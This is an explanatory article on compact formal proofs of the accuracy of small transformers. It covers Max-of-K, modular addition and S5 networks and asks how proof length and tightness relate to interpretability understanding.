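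These are selected from 102 strategies. Two are brute force and the cubic proof. The other 100 are sub-cubic, and each combines one of five ways of handling the direct path with one of ten ways of bounding the attention remainder, with or without the mean+diff trick.

At this size, the low-rank and quadratic proofs are hardly any shorter than the plain sub-cubic one, and the low-rank attention proof is listed as longer. With a vocabulary of 64 and a width of 32, replacing v²d by vd² only halves that term, and the extra bookkeeping cancels the saving. The low-rank and quadratic proofs give up accuracy for a better growth rate in some of their parts, which would make them shorter with a vocabulary much larger than the width, as in language models.

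The bounds also vary between networks that are almost equally accurate, because they depend on details of each network's weights. The low-rank attention proof, for example, proves a bound of 78.4% for the closely studied network, well above the average of about 67% across networks.

### Longer lists

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. Each additional number multiplies the number of possible lists by 64, but a pure list still has at most three distinct numbers. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to networks trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, including one set of networks with a vocabulary of 128. For these networks, they estimated the true accuracy by sampling and calculated how much computation brute force would take.

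| List length | Vocabulary | True accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 99.9% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.9% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.7% | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

They estimate that brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes. This is the clearest practical success in the study, because no one could have obtained a guaranteed bound for these networks by running them on every input. The bounds become looser as the lists grow. With the cubic proof, the gap between the proved and the estimated accuracy is about 11 percentage points for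 20 numbers, compared with less than 5 for four numbers.

The longer lists increase the number of possible inputs, but the networks still have one layer and one head and run the same simple algorithm. The results show that a compact proof can cover an enormous number of inputs when the network treats most of them in the same way, but not how the proof's length or tightness would change for a network with more parts.

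### What the proofs did not compress

Gross and colleagues found no way to verify the OV circuit with little computation. Every sub-cubic proof multiplies out the circuit's full table, so the term v²d remains in all their growth rates. The attention table was easier to compress because one pattern, the preference for larger numbers, explains almost all of it. Copying requires the network to distinguish all 64 numbers using vectors only 32 numbers wide. The weights do this for most numbers, but the team didn't understand how, and they give this as part of the reason the step remains uncompressed. Gross's seminar slides from February 2024 list a geometric method for the OV circuit as work in progress, and the published study still describes it as unfinished.

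The researchers also concede that Max-of-K is a toy task and that their networks lack components found in ordinary language models. The networks have no MLP layers, which hold a large share of the weights in a full-size transformer, and no layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between steps. The proofs also did not lead to any qualitatively new insight into the networks. The researchers had already found the algorithm with standard interpretability methods, and the proofs mainly measured how much of the networks' accuracy that explanation could guarantee.

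## Whether shorter proofs show better understanding

Gross told Filan that he first wanted proofs for their own sake and only later saw them as a way to measure how well people understand a network. In a blog post accompanying the study, Gross and colleagues proposed that constructing a compact proof with a good bound requires and implies understanding of the network's mechanism. In the study itself, they write more cautiously that shorter proofs "seem to" require and provide understanding. To test this, they needed a measure of understanding other than the proof's length.

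### Unexplained dimensionality

Lawrence Chan developed the measure the team calls unexplained dimensionality. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the proof's structural assumptions. A lower number means the proof relies on more understanding.

Gross and colleagues count the parameters by dividing a proof's treatment of the network into white boxes and black boxes. In a white box, the prover uses some known structure, such as the attention table being close to rank one. A black box is a part the prover treats as an arbitrary function, and its number of dimensions is the number of values in a full table of that function. For example, a function that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens has 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions. The proof's total is the sum over its black boxes.

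In the brute-force proof for lists of four numbers, the whole network is one black box. A table of its outputs would hold 64 logits for each of the 16,777,216 lists, or 2³⁰ (about a billion) numbers. The cubic proof divides the network into paths, which leaves three 64 × 64 tables for attention, copying and the direct path, and two 64 × 4 tables for the effects of position. Together they hold 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴. Assuming that the attention table is rank one reduces it from 4,096 numbers to 128, enough for one column and one row.

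| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive. The contrast is even larger for longer lists. With 20 numbers, brute force leaves 2¹²⁶ dimensions unexplained, while the cubic proof still leaves about 2¹⁴.

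### How much the correlation shows

The trend comes mostly from the first two rows. Among the other proofs, the figures differ by at most a factor of two and follow no clear order. The low-rank attention proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic proof but takes more operations. Also treating the direct path as low-rank raises the unexplained dimensionality back to 2¹³, even though the prover then assumes more structure. Gross and colleagues rounded all these figures to the nearest power of two, so small differences mean little.

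The definitions also give reason to expect some correlation between unexplained dimensionality and proof length. Unexplained dimensionality counts the entries that the prover has to go through one by one, and length counts the work of going through them. Both depend on the proof strategy and the size of the network, not on what the network learned. A prover could assume that an untrained network's attention table is rank one and get the same low unexplained dimensionality, because the false assumption would affect only the bound.

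The measure also misses some of the understanding in the proofs. The mean+diff trick relies on a fact about the networks and doubles the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof establishes, but the unexplained dimensionality is 2¹³ with or without it. Proof length doesn't fall in proportion to the understanding gained. The step from brute force to the cubic proof is by far the largest in the table, but Gross told Filan that the only insight it needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

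Tightness alone can't measure understanding, because across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. The cubic proof, for example, uses far less of the interpretation than the quadratic proofs but establishes a much higher accuracy. Gross and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful interpretation gives a better bound. But people use extra understanding mainly to shorten proofs, and shortening a proof usually loosens the bound because the simplified description never matches the network exactly. A fair comparison must therefore hold either length or tightness fixed.

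The interpretation, the proofs and the measure of understanding are also not independent, because the same team produced all three. The team had already found the algorithm when it wrote the shorter proofs, so the study shows that understanding can shorten a proof. It is weaker evidence that a short proof requires understanding, because nobody tried to find one without it. A direct test might run an automated proof search on the same networks without the interpretation, then check whether the shortest proofs it finds rely on the same facts.

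The team's best evidence that compact proofs require understanding is that the OV circuit, which they couldn't verify without a lot of compute, is also the part they didn't fully understand. Their evidence that proofs *provide* understanding is more modest. For example, replacing the direct path's contribution for each query with the average over all queries barely weakens the bound, which shows that the direct path depends little on the query. However, a plot of the weights also shows this.

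### Tighter bounds at the same length

A second finding concerns differences in tightness between proofs of the same length. All 151 networks run the same algorithm, but some have attention tables that are closer to rank one than others. Gross and colleagues measure this closeness by dividing a table's largest singular value by its second largest. The ratio averages about 620, with a standard deviation of about 130. Applying one strategy to every network keeps the length fixed, so any difference in tightness must come from the weights.

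Networks with higher ratios tended to get tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for a strategy that bounds the remainder of the attention table with singular value decomposition. The bound's tightness rose by about 2 percentage points for every increase of 100 in the ratio, with an R² of 0.41, so the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. With the same strategy, R² was 0.37 for lists of five numbers and 0.22 for lists of 20. For lists of ten, it was 0.23 with a vocabulary of 64 and 0.42 with a vocabulary of 128.

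This is better evidence than the correlation with unexplained dimensionality, though it is not very surprising. The prover calculates the rank-one part exactly and assumes the worst case for the remainder, so a smaller remainder should lower the proven accuracy less. The result confirms that the bound varies with how well one explanation fits different networks. Researchers more often need to choose between explanations of the same network, and this experiment doesn't test whether the bound helps with that. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports more relevant evidence from later work on modular addition and group operations, where more detailed explanations led to better bounds.

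### Explanations that other measures accept

Gross developed compact proofs as a measure that would rule out two bad explanations. The first is the whole network, given as an explanation of itself. The second is "it computes max", which describes what a perfect Max-of-K network does but not how.

The first one passes causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* to measure how well a hypothesis accounts for a model's behaviour. The hypothesis specifies what information each part of the model carries and how the model combines it. The researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. For example, to test the hypothesis that the query doesn't affect where a Max-of-K network attends, the researcher would compute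 the attention scores with a query from another random list and check whether the network still finds the maximum. If accuracy drops, the hypothesis has left something out.

This tests faithfulness, but a hypothesis that every detail of every part of the network matters allows no swaps and so gets a perfect score. One option is to penalise hypotheses for the number of components they include. Gross objected that this ties explanations to the network's own way of dividing up the computation, when a different division might be clearer. But if researchers can choose their own components, they can keep the penalty small by defining a single component that runs the whole network.

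Causal scrubbing can also pass a hypothesis that is wrong. Swaps may improve the output on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also argues that the method cannot distinguish hypotheses with equivalent outputs. A commenter replied that this depends on how much detail the hypothesis gives. A hypothesis that splits quicksort into its separate steps will fail the test on a model that uses merge sort, even though both algorithms produce the same sorted list.

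Measures based on description length have the opposite weakness. They reject the whole network as an explanation because its weights take many bits to write down, but they favour "it computes max", which takes hardly any. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) tries to build a sounder measure on the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that needs the fewest bits. It treats the quality of an explanation as a combination of faithfulness and complexity, and adds a consistency condition that an interpretation of the model's parts must agree with the behaviour of the whole. The paper concedes that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and are therefore a poor model of human understanding. Description length ignores the time a computation takes, so a few lines of text count as simple even if the computation they describe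 would take centuries to carry out.

Unless the prover adds further insight, turning either of the bad explanations into a proof takes brute force, which makes the proof longer. Neither explanation therefore does well on both length and tightness. Gross and colleagues accordingly describe proof length as the first objective measure of an explanation's compression that "avoids trivial Goodharting", meaning that people can't easily raise the score without improving the explanation.

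A proof's score can change for reasons other than understanding. The max row-diff trick more than doubles the accuracy proved with low-rank attention, but it is a general inequality about matrices that someone could apply without knowing what the network does. A loose bound may therefore reflect a gap in the prover's mathematics rather than in their understanding of the network. A short proof may also be unreadable, particularly if a machine found it. Gross suggested to Filan that an automated process might translate such proofs back into intuition, but nobody has built one.

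Gross called causal scrubbing "pretty great" and thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like it. Researchers would add up the computation needed to show that the explanation matches the network and the computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts. That total would penalise both bad explanations.

### Gross's grading of the field

When Filan asked how well mechanistic interpretability has done, Gross proposed two scales. Causal scrubbing could measure how faithful an explanation is, and the growth rate of the proof's length could measure how deep it is. His target is again for the length to grow with the number of weights plus the number of data points, instead of their product. Most of the remaining length of a proof that reaches this target comes from matching the explanation to the weights, so a deeper account of how the task can be done would hardly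 shorten it.

In Max-of-K, the data points needn't be read because a formula gives the number of lists in each group. The target is then about the number of weights, 8,320, while the sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million operations. The quadratic proofs reduce the number of operations for the attention and direct-path calculations to the order of the target, but they lose much of the accuracy. Gross still thought the Max-of-K work had done a "somewhat decent job" and had found the main structure of those networks.

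Gross was much harsher about the rest of the field, saying that, judged strictly by compact proofs, the interpretability that everyone is doing is "horrible". Researchers typically pick a small part of a model and a small part of its data, and running their explanation on that data takes about as much computation as running the model. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few active features, show how to group inputs at one layer but not what the network does before or after it. Gross rated crosscoders and attribution-based parameter decomposition more highly because they are meant to cover the whole network and the whole dataset. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary of features for many layers at once, while attribution-based parameter decomposition splits the weights into simpler components.

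Gross expected only very simple insights to be usable in proofs about large language models. For example, a prover might merge two inputs that differ only in the capitalisation of a word, since the model probably treats them alike. He guessed that most interpretations more complicated than that would make the bound vacuous, but he had not tested this.

Gross also gave the main reply to his own verdict, that a proof requires something most interpretability researchers aren't trying to provide. By his analogy, a biologist can explain how a person grows without showing that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison, but a proof that the person will grow would have to show this. Gross thinks the field is doing well at discovering how networks can perform interesting tasks at all, but has spent much less effort on ruling out other behaviour. In the proofs for Max-of-K and group operations,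 he said, essentially all the work goes into bounding the difference between the explanation and the real network.

Whether this reply is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that fails in rare cases can still give a researcher new ideas about how networks represent language. But an auditor cannot rely on it to rule out dangerous behaviour, so for that purpose it deserves its low grade.

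*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) provides evidence on that second use from outside the compact-proofs group. Ladner and Althoff studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate MLP layers using sparse features, in five small language models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Replacing one word with a synonym often changed many of the 20 most active features. In the worst-affected layer, the original and altered sentences shared about 8 of the 20 for GPT-2's autoencoder and about 16 for its transcoder. The other models fell in between.

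Ladner and Althoff then proved upper limits on how far each replacement's output could differ from the model's own across a range of synonym substitutions. The limits were loose, and looser still in later layers. Attacks also found larger real differences in those layers, so weak proof methods can't fully explain the looser limits. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 to be easier to verify cut the proved limit by about 90% and left fewer features active. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of the single-word substitutions. The guarantees apply only near given sentences and cover one layer at a time, so they test whether a common tool is faithful there and don't bound any model's accuracy.

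### The explanatory virtues

Length and tightness don't capture every quality that people value in explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi drew a broader list from the philosophy of science, choosing properties they consider signs of truth. The list includes virtues from Bayesian accounts, such as precision, which means making narrow and risky predictions. Thomas Kuhn's criteria include simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning success in predicting things the explanation wasn't built to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, so any small change would make it fit the data worse or make it more complex. They also value explanations that appeal to general laws.

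They used a rubric to grade how well clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs take these virtues into account. Of the four methods, only compact proofs are purely a way to evaluate explanations that come from elsewhere. Compact proofs did well. They reward accuracy through the tightness of the bound and simplicity through the length of the proof, and precise explanations allow tighter bounds. They also got full marks for being falsifiable, favouring explanations that are hard to vary, and requiring a causal account of the mechanism.

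The framework leads to a similar conclusion about brute force. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the "straightforward explanation" of an output as the full record of the network's computation on that input. This explanation is accurate, causal and falsifiable, but it isn't simple or fruitful, and it is easy to vary because slightly changing a single weight usually makes no difference. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, so they judge the straightforward explanation valid but not good.

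Compact proofs got their lowest mark for unification, which means accounting for many observations with the same ideas. A proof about Max-of-K gets no shorter if the mechanism it describes also appears in language models, and separate explanations of two networks could score as well as one explanation that covers both. Compact proofs got a middling mark for using general laws, while the other three methods did poorly. To illustrate this shortcoming, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers who catalogue a model's features to a biologist who names every species of beetle but never asks how they evolved.

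These grades are judgements, not measurements, and Jaburi has co-authored work on compact proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the method a potential "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, but add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

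## Proofs for modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-K networks had no MLP layers, so the first proofs did not have to handle the part of a transformer that is hardest to compress. A prover can multiply linear steps into a single table, but a ReLU between two steps prevents this. Two follow-up studies, both co-authored by Gross, analyzed networks that depend on ReLU units. Other researchers had already published explanations of these networks, and trying to turn those explanations into proofs exposed gaps in them.

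### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. Modular addition works the same way on a clock with any number of hours. Yip and colleagues trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock, where 50 + 20 gives 11. The networks trained on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers and learned to add every pair correctly. Each network is a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. The team fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, so only the MLP does nonlinear computation.

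Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks trained on modular addition place the numbers around a circle. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then described how networks with fixed attention use the circle to add, and named the method the "pizza" algorithm. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, the network averages the points at 270° and 150°, which gives a point at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by how close it is to this angle.

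A trained network does this at several frequencies at once. The frequency is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle before returning to the start. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If k is a frequency converted into an angle per hour, its contribution to the logit for answer c is proportional to

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

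The first factor, the distance of the averaged point from the centre of the circle, is the same for every c. The second is largest when c is the right answer.

This account left out how ReLU neurons could double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input pair to confirm that it does so, which amounts to a brute-force proof for that layer.

### Neurons as boxes under a curve

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, k, and can be described by a phase, φ. Apart from a scaling factor, the neuron's activation is ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]. The weight connecting it to answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. In the closely studied network, this relationship holds almost exactly, with an R² above 0.99.

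The MLP's output for one frequency is then a sum over neurons with different phases. Yip and colleagues recognised this sum as a numerical integral, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of boxes. Each neuron supplies one box. Its phase determines where the network measures the curve's height, and the size of its weights determines the box's width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become

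∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The right side is the score that the pizza algorithm needs.

Five evenly spaced neurons are enough to see this on the 12-hour clock. For 9 + 5, the angle k(a + b)/2 is 210°. The table gives each neuron's contribution to the answer 2, for which kc is 60°.

| Phase φ | Activation: ReLU[cos(210° + φ)] | Output weight: cos(60° + 2φ) | Product |
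|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.208 | −0.914 | −0.190 |
| 144° | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| 216° | 0.407 | −0.669 | −0.272 |
| 288° | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.511. Each box is 1.257 radians wide, a fifth of the circle, so the total area is 0.64, close to the exact value of 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.56 for the answer 1 and 0.55 for the answer 3, so the network would correctly choose 2.

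The formula holds for every pair of inputs because of a symmetry. Changing a + b shifts the ReLU part of the curve around the circle, and shifting the starting point of an integral over a full circle doesn't change its value. Writing θ for φ + k(a + b)/2 turns the integral into

cos(k(a + b − c)) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ

A second term, which contains a sine, cancels because its values on the two halves of the circle are opposite. The remaining integral is ⅔, whatever the inputs and the answer are. Gross told Filan that the argument hardly depends on which nonlinearity the network uses. The prover mainly has to show that this number is positive, and the symmetry extends the result to all inputs.

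### A cheap bound on the integration error

A real network has finitely many neurons, so a proof has to bound the difference between the boxes and the exact integral. Yip and colleagues used the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. This means that the top of a box differs from the curve at any point by at most twice that point's distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum differences gives one error bound that covers every a, b and c.

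They measured errors relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. The bounds for the four frequencies range from 0.48 to 0.70. The actual errors, which they found by trying all inputs, are only 0.03 to 0.05.

The MLP layer has about 131,000 weights, so running it on all 3,481 pairs takes about 460 million multiplications. The target is about 135,000 steps, enough to read every weight and every input once. Once the prover has the neurons' phases and box widths, calculating the error bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons, which is well within that target.

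The bound isn't yet a compact proof of the network's accuracy. It covers the integral for each frequency and the small departures from exact phase doubling, but leaves out several smaller terms, such as the MLP's biases and the path that bypasses the MLP. Yip and colleagues also did not show how to check, within the same computing budget, that the weights follow the idealised pattern. They left this to future work and expected it to be fairly straightforward.

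The explanation also fits many networks, but not all. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. These 100 networks gave 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 82% of them the actual integration errors were all below 0.1. For these pairs, the median bound was just under half of the vacuous level.

### Why the chosen points work so well

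The bounds are more than ten times looser than the actual errors because they are calculated as if every box erred in the same direction. In the five-neuron example, this method gives an error bound of 3.9, while the actual error for the answer 2 is about 0.025. In the trained networks, boxes overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so many overestimates and underestimates cancel. Yip and colleagues observed this cancellation but had no efficient way to calculate how much cancels.

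Gross told Filan that they know which points the network uses, but not why those points give such a good approximation. He said he kept finding gaps like this. Whenever he got stuck compressing a proof, he would look more closely and realise he didn't understand that part of the network after all.

The closely studied network has roughly 116 neurons for frequency 12. That many equal-width boxes at random phases would typically give an error of about a quarter, but Yip and colleagues measured 5%, so chance alone doesn't explain the accuracy. Later studies of similar networks disagree about how regular the phases are. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a nearly even spread within each frequency, which would make many of the errors cancel. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the phases as independent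 and uniformly distributed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), groups of neurons had an even spread only about half the time. An even spread therefore can't fully explain the accuracy of every network.

### A missing part of the pizza algorithm

Analyzing the MLP also explained why the logits matched the "clock" algorithm's formula better than the pizza algorithm's. If the networks ran only the pizza algorithm, their logits should depend on the distance factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. But the clock formula, which omits this factor, had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. Nanda and colleagues had found the clock algorithm in networks with ordinary attention.

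The distance factor is a weakness of the pizza algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 are on opposite sides, so their average is the centre of the circle and there is no angle to double. On a 59-hour clock, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are, and the scores for different answers are then almost equal.

Yip and colleagues found that about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. A neuron with main frequency 12, for example, usually has a small component at 24. This component adds to the right answer's score exactly when the averaged point is near the centre. It makes the logits look like those of the clock algorithm, although the main computation is still the pizza algorithm.

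### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and when three or more elements are combined in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first.

Wu and colleagues mainly studied the group S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. For example, swapping the first two cards and then the second and third turns ABC into BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They receive two rearrangements, x and y, and must output their combination.

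Two earlier studies had explained such networks in different ways. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix. They used representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns matrices to the elements of a group so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices for x and y, and the output weights convert the product back into a rearrangement. But they didn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

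Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead detect cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. One such block contains the 24 rearrangements that move the card in position 1 to position 4. A neuron doesn't fire when the combined rearrangement belongs to its block. When it fires, it raises the logits of the rearrangements outside the block, so the network can find the answer by elimination. Wu and colleagues noted that this account leaves out how strongly a neuron fires for results outside its block, and the elimination fails if the neuron often barely fires for them.

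### How the two explanations fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't specify how the neurons work together. Their explanation, first published as *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, adds a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. For rearrangements of four cards, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement permutes the corners in the same way as the cards. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

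In this simplest case, their formula reduces to arithmetic with five numbers, one for each card position. The numbers might be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. There is a neuron for every pair of positions j and i, which tests whether the combined rearrangement moves a card from j to i. Suppose the network has to find the result of doing y and then x. Apart from scaling, the neuron's activation is

ReLU(number of the position that x moves to i − number of the position to which y moves j)

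If the combined rearrangement moves a card from j to i, then y first moves it to some middle position and x moves it from there to i. Both numbers belong to that middle position, so their difference is zero and the neuron does not fire. When the neuron fires, it lowers the logit of every rearrangement that moves a card from j to i, relative to the others.

For example, suppose y moves a card from position 1 to position 3, and x moves the card in position 3 to position 5. The neuron for "1 to 5" calculates 0 − 0 and does not fire. If x also moves the card in position 5 to position 4, the neuron for "1 to 4" calculates 2 − 0 and fires, which counts against every answer that moves the first card to position 4.

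Some neurons for wrong moves are also inactive, because their differences are negative. But every wrong answer activates at least one neuron that counts against it. The five differences for any answer add up to zero, since each position's number is added once and subtracted once. A wrong answer has at least one nonzero difference, so at least one must be positive.

The explanation also accounts for the silence that Stander and colleagues had noticed and shows how the neurons use the matrices. It solves a puzzle from *A Toy Model of Universality* as well: why networks trained on S₅ learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. Wu and colleagues showed that the common one needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

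### The bounds each explanation supports

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 120² = 14,400 pairs. In the idealised network that follows the new explanation exactly, changing x or y only changes which neuron does which part of the calculation. So the right answer's lead is the same for every pair, and the prover can find it by running the idealised network once. The prover must then bound the difference between the idealised network and the real one, using the same kind of matrix bounds as the Max-of-K proofs.

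Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and wrote one proof strategy based on cosets and another based on their own explanation.

| Basis of the proof | Networks | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100 | 100% |
| Cosets | 100 | 0% |
| New explanation | 100 | 50.4% |
| New explanation, where inspection found no mismatch | 55 | 91.7% |

The proof established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks but gave a bound of 0% for about half, so the average bound was 50.4%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. This advantage should grow with the size of the group, because the proof's computation grows with the square of the number of elements, while brute force's grows with the cube.

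Wu and colleagues found two common departures from their explanation in the networks with poor bounds. In some networks, different neurons used different sets of numbers for the card positions, so the symmetry did not hold. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. They speculated that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

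This is good evidence that compact proofs can reveal gaps in an explanation. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier studies, so checking for those properties wouldn't have distinguished the networks that Wu and colleagues understood from the rest. Stander and colleagues had also tested their coset explanation by intervening on activations, but when Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which that explanation cannot be right, the results pointed in the same direction.

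The 0% bound is weaker evidence against the coset explanation, because that explanation left many details open and the proof had to assume the worst about all of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Their new explanation suggests that the two earlier ones were mostly incomplete, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi present them as mutually inconsistent. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit the new explanation if and only if they have both of the properties that the earlier studies found.

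When a proof fails because a network doesn't fully match its explanation, researchers can also change the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming 2025 study by Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross titled *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, but give no results from it.

### Symmetry outside mathematics

In both studies, most of the compression came from symmetry. Shifting the integral or relabelling the vectors allowed one calculation to cover every input. Gross told Filan that the two symmetries are in some sense the same, and that the one in the modular addition networks inspired the work on groups.

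Filan objected that such symmetries are to be expected, because group theory is the study of symmetry. Language has no obvious equivalent of rotating a clock or reordering cards, so success on these tasks might be weak evidence that the approach would work on language models.

Gross replied that the proofs need something more general than rotations and reflections. In the modular addition networks, he said, some differences between inputs are irrelevant to the network, and they are irrelevant in the same way across many cases. He expects to find both properties in language. Synonyms, for example, should mostly have the same effect, so a prover could treat them as one case. More generally, he argued that a network can only generalise to new inputs if it treats them like inputs it has already seen.

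This is a good reason to expect some compression in any network that generalises, but it doesn't show there will be enough for a useful proof. The symmetries of modular addition and S₅ are exact features of the task, so the only errors come from the network's imperfect weights. Synonyms, by contrast, are only roughly interchangeable, so a proof that treated them as one case would have to allow for every difference in how the network handles them. Neither study tested how much that would weaken the bound.

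## Why small errors ruin worst-case bounds

Suppose an explanation of a network leaves out a thousand terms, each of which is either +0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10 or −10. If their signs are unrelated, most cancel and the total is typically about 0.3, because the size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms (√1000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32). An error of 0.3 might not change any of the network's answers, while an error of 10 could change nearly all of them. A prover who doesn't know how the signs are related has to allow for an error of 10.

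The prover can get a tighter bound if the signs are known to be independent. For example, if a separate coin flip in the input sets each sign, a version of Hoeffding's inequality implies that the total falls outside ±1 on at most 1.4% of inputs. Counting those inputs as wrong would then lower an accuracy bound by at most 1.4 percentage points. In a trained network, however, fixed weights determine the signs and the same input affects many terms, so the prover can't assume independence.

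Gross and colleagues call small leftover terms "structureless noise" when they have no known pattern and a proof must bound them in the worst case. They consider this noise a key challenge for compact proofs, and Gross's seminar slides list it as the remaining bottleneck.

### Noise in the attention scores

The Max-of-K networks are an example of the damage this noise can do. Their table of attention scores is the product of four matrices: the query token's embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the token attended to. Each matrix has one or two simple, dominant patterns and a leftover. Gross and colleagues split each embedding into three pieces and each of the other two matrices into two, which turns the full product into a sum of 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 smaller products. Of these, 35 contain at least one of the simple patterns, so C can calculate them exactly with little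 computation. The last is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries look like random draws from a bell curve.

This last product seems to do nothing useful. Gross told Filan he thought the network performed better with only the rank-one part of its attention table. But the product isn't zero, so the proof has to bound how much it varies within each row. In the closely studied network, it varies by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so the noise is at most about a quarter of that increase and hardly affects which number gets the most attention.

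C can find the figure of 1.85 by multiplying out all four leftovers. Every cheaper method that Gross and colleagues tried gives a higher bound:

| Method | Growth rate | Bound on the spread | Equivalent in steps of one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out everything | v²d | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part, then use the max row-diff trick | vd² | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
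| Largest singular values of the four leftovers, multiplied | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick applied repeatedly | vd | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four leftovers, multiplied | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

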